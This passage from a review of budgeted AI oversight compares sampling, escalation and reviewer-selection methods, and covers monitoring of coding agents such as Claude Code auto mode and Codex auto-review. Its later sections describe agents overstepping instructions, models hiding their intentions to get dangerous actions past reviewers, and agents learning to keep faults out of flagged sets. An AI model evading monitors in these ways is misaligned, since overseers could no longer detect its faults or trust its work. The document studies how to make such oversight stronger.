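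To fix this, Li and colleagues mix the two rules and estimate the best mixture from the data. If a company with a budget for checking 12% of outputs gave each rule half the weight, every output would have at least a 6% chance of a check, so no detected fault could count as more than 17 faults. In the survey, the tuned mixture was never worse than either rule across 500 trials per setting. In three tasks that used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence, it was essentially never worse than either rule and sometimes much better than both. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to how much error in the uncertainty scores the user allows for.

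Mixing uncertainty-based and uniform sampling in fixed proportions may be no better than uniform sampling alone. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran Zrnic and Candès's published code on the same survey and averaged ten runs. Uniform sampling alone produced slightly narrower confidence intervals than the original setting, which weights the two methods equally. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, the intervals from uniform sampling were comparable and often narrower.

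Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a certain learning rule ends up checking at the highest rate the budget allows. That theorem doesn't explain the experiments, because the rule must set its checking probability without using information about the current item. The experimental results are more likely due to uncertainty scores that predicted errors poorly. An overseer who only wants to estimate an error rate should therefore start with uniform sampling and move away from it when past checks show that the scores predict errors.

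### Choosing a reviewer with fewer answers

Some questions can be answered with far fewer checks than it takes to estimate an error rate. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) consider a team that can either keep an AI model's draft answers or release those of one of several AI reviewers that have read the drafts. To find out which option gets the most answers right on a fixed batch of questions, the team pays for verified answers, or *keys*, one question at a time.

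A model's accuracy when it works alone is a poor guide to its value as a reviewer. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly, but when each reviewed a third model's drafts, one finished with 762 correct answers and the other with 813. They fixed similar numbers of errors, but the first changed 122 correct answers to wrong ones, while the second changed only 66.

Bui and Mai's adaptive method finds the option that is safest to choose so far, and then opens the key expected to do most to rule out its rivals. It stops when no rival could turn out better by more than a set margin, whatever the unopened keys contain. The main tests used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with four sets of options, and computer-generated numerical reports. Every method had to meet the same standard, a margin of one percentage point, so the comparison is of how many keys each needed on average:

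| Order in which the method opens keys | MMLU (700 questions) | Numerical reports (256) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 599.0 | 247.7 |
| Random, starting where answers differ | 250.2 | 159.2 |
| Best simple rule on earlier data | 239.2 | 159.2 |
| Entropy rule | 250.6 | 154.3 |
| Adaptive method | 222.7 | 157.3 |
| Minimum possible with hindsight | 145.2 | 118.0 |

The adaptive method needed 6.9% fewer keys than the best simple rule on MMLU and 1.2% fewer on the numerical reports. The entropy rule, which opens the key expected to most reduce uncertainty about which option is best, did better there. Almost all the saving over random checks comes from starting with questions where the answers differ. On MMLU, that alone saves 349 keys, and the adaptive method saves only 28 more.

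Learning from past data added very little. The adaptive method used 300 extra MMLU keys to estimate which answers were likely to be right, and this saved 2.1 keys per decision compared with assuming all answers were equally likely. If the company had to buy those 300 keys, it would need about 143 such decisions to recover the cost.

The adaptive method chose better reviewers than a ranking by stand-alone accuracy, with 79.7% of new MMLU questions answered correctly instead of 76.8%. But opening all 700 keys and comparing the reviewers' final answers gave 80.0%. The improvement came from judging reviewers on the work they would do, not from the order of the checks. The numerical reports showed no improvement.

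Another of Bui and Mai's tests shows that answering such a narrow question can leave most errors undetected. Two ways of reporting forecast errors for Singapore's electricity demand gave the same figure in 43 of 48 reports. Recalculating the other five showed that both methods were wrong every time, which proved that they were right equally often overall. Recalculating the 43 showed that both were also wrong in 35 of them. A random check of five of those 43 would almost certainly have revealed some of these shared errors.

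### One threshold or several

Bui and Mai's method uses information about which answers differ. An overseer with only one output per task has to rely on a risk signal, which may be more accurate for some kinds of output than for others. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* tests what happens when a policy doesn't account for this difference in accuracy. Three language models each wrote 500 short programs for problems in the MBPP collection, and two of them also answered 5,000 mathematics problems from the MATH collection. The policies used the models' uncertainty about each word or symbol to choose what to check.

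The simplest policy divided the uncertainty score by the expected cost of a check and used one threshold for everything. A more sophisticated learner adjusted the scoring formula and the effective price of checks after every result. Another simple policy sorted outputs into four groups by expected cost and gave each its own threshold. With a budget of 20% of the cost of checking everything, the share of checks that found an error was:

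| Task and model | Random | One threshold | Online learner | Four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 61.0% | 61.9% | 66.1% |
| MBPP, LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 68.6% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 61.0% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 24.6% | 38.4% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| MATH, LLaMA3-8B | 60.8% | 77.4% | 68.1% | 75.8% |

The online learner was barely better than a single threshold on programs and much worse on mathematics. Four thresholds did best on programs, beating one threshold by 3.4 to 17.0 percentage points at every budget in the main results. But on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, they did worse than one threshold at most of the budgets, by as much as 20.2 points at a 10% budget.

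The gains on programs may also be smaller than they look, because the hit rate doesn't account for how many checks a policy makes. In the paper's breakdown by cost group for Qwen3-8B, the single threshold checked 31% of the lowest-cost programs, of which 42% were wrong, and only 15% of the highest-cost programs, of which 71% were wrong. Four thresholds checked 19% of each. Adding up the groups shows that both policies found about 64 of the roughly 279 faulty programs, using about 107 checks with the single threshold and about 101 with four. The four thresholds therefore had a higher hit rate because they found about the same number of errors with fewer checks.

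The paper also proposes a trial period to decide between one threshold and four. The overseer uses four only if they do at least as well as one in the trial, and if both the error rate and the signal's accuracy vary enough between groups. At a 20% budget, this rule came close to the better policy on all five tasks. The trial used half of the data, with known answers, so it makes most sense when the overseer will use the chosen policy for a long time.

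### Escalating doubtful cases

An overseer can also run a cheap check on every output and an expensive one only on doubtful cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts an inexpensive AI judge's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other outputs to a stronger AI judge. People are involved only in the evaluation, where they settle disputed labels in a set of 990 items.

Adaptive spot-checking works only if the cheap judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. For pairs of answers with similar styles, a randomly chosen wrong verdict had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were no guide. When the style was misleading, this fell to 76%. On prose with no reference answer, every AI judge tested was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance, so few of the errors would reach the stronger judge.

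Escalation to people has the same weakness. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes an earlier method, Cascaded Selective Evaluation, which escalates when confidence is low and aims to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with human judgements. The overseer still needs to check some confident verdicts at random to notice when such verdicts have become unreliable.

The possible saving depends on the cheap judge's price relative to the strong judge's. In *Who Drifted*, a cheap verdict costs an eighth as much as a strong one. Running the cheap judge on everything and the strong judge on a random 10% costs 22.5% as much as using the strong judge throughout. No sampling rule can bring this below 12.5%, because the cheap judge still runs on everything. If the strong check is a $50 human review, the cheap judge adds almost nothing to the total cost.

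Escalation can also remove false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI classifier decides whether potentially risky actions may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter examines each of these actions, and a slower check with step-by-step reasoning examines only those that the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions, the slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. A later check that sees only flagged actions can't reduce misses, and it adds to them whenever it clears a dangerous action.

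### Code review in practice

Large companies have started to use such rules on real code, although their results are not comparisons at equal budget. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automated reviewer, which was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day by October 2025. OpenAI deliberately let it miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this is positive:

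*P*(correct) × saving − cost of verifying the comment − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose it costs $50 to verify a comment and a false alarm does another $100 of damage. A warning about a $2,000 fault is then worth making if it has more than a 7% chance of being right, while a warning about a $100 fault needs more than a 75% chance. A reviewer with a single confidence threshold would therefore give too few warnings about serious faults or too many about minor ones.

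The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human-written code. These figures measure whether people find the comments useful, but don't cover faults the reviewer missed. Even judging a comment can be slow. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalled dismissing some comments as wrong and realising only after an hour's work that they were right.

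*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains how Meta uses risk scores to decide which code changes can skip human review. To skip it, a change must pass fixed rules, a risk threshold and an AI review. Meta also takes past results into account for one AI tool, which works from standard sets of instructions. Each set needs 60 days with no serious incidents and few reversals before its changes can skip human review. Changes from sets with strong records qualify if they are in the safer half by risk score, while changes from other sets must be in the safest fifth.

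The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put about 331,000 into use. Meta later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. But the system chooses the safest changes, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents, so the other 90% would have about a thirteenth of that group's incident rate even if review had no effect.

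Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and saw no sign of harm. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Sending a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers anyway would show much more clearly whether the looser threshold does harm.

### Approvals without attention

The budget calculations so far assume that a reviewer's miss rate stays the same however many checks they make, but data from coding agents suggest that it doesn't. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission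 prompts switched off.

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

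Checking a flagged change would be worth $27 if the company's reviewers caught 17% of faults, and $8 if they caught 5%. Both values are below the $50 cost of a review, although a click on a permission prompt costs far less than $50. People could therefore catch more faults if they were asked to check fewer outputs and gave each one more attention.

These testers would not have added much as a backup either. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them, or 5%. They did worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest, another sign of shared blind spots.

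OpenAI uses a similar system for Codex, in which a separate AI agent reviews only actions that would cross the limits of a restricted environment, or sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

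This saves a lot of human attention, but it depends on the sandbox being a good indicator of risk. OpenAI warns that a model hiding its intentions could make a dangerous request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never checks.

### When the checked system can respond

None of the equal-budget comparisons let the checked system respond to the checking rule. Bui and Mai replayed saved answers, *Heteroskedastic Signals* scored outputs produced without regard to the checking policy, and the tests of active statistical inference used existing datasets. The results therefore apply to honest errors but may not apply to a system that learns what the overseer checks.

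Deployed systems can respond to being checked. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, it gives a reason, and the agent tries something else. This is useful if the agent finds a safer method, but it also teaches the agent what the reviewer will accept. OpenAI therefore stops a run after repeated denials, and Anthropic's auto mode returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. The risk is greater for OpenAI's code reviewer because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for code written to avoid detection by comparing how often the reviewer finds useful problems in AI-written and human-written code, but they say they have no clean direct measure.

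The closest thing to a test came from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve its classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic hadn't seen. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks weren't adapted to the improved classifier, so only the defender adapted in this test.

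In the running example, if the AI agent learned to keep all 100 of its weekly faults out of the flagged group, the company's 1,000 targeted checks would find none of them. The company might mistake this for an improvement in the agent's work. But the 200 random checks would find about two faults a week instead of 0.4.
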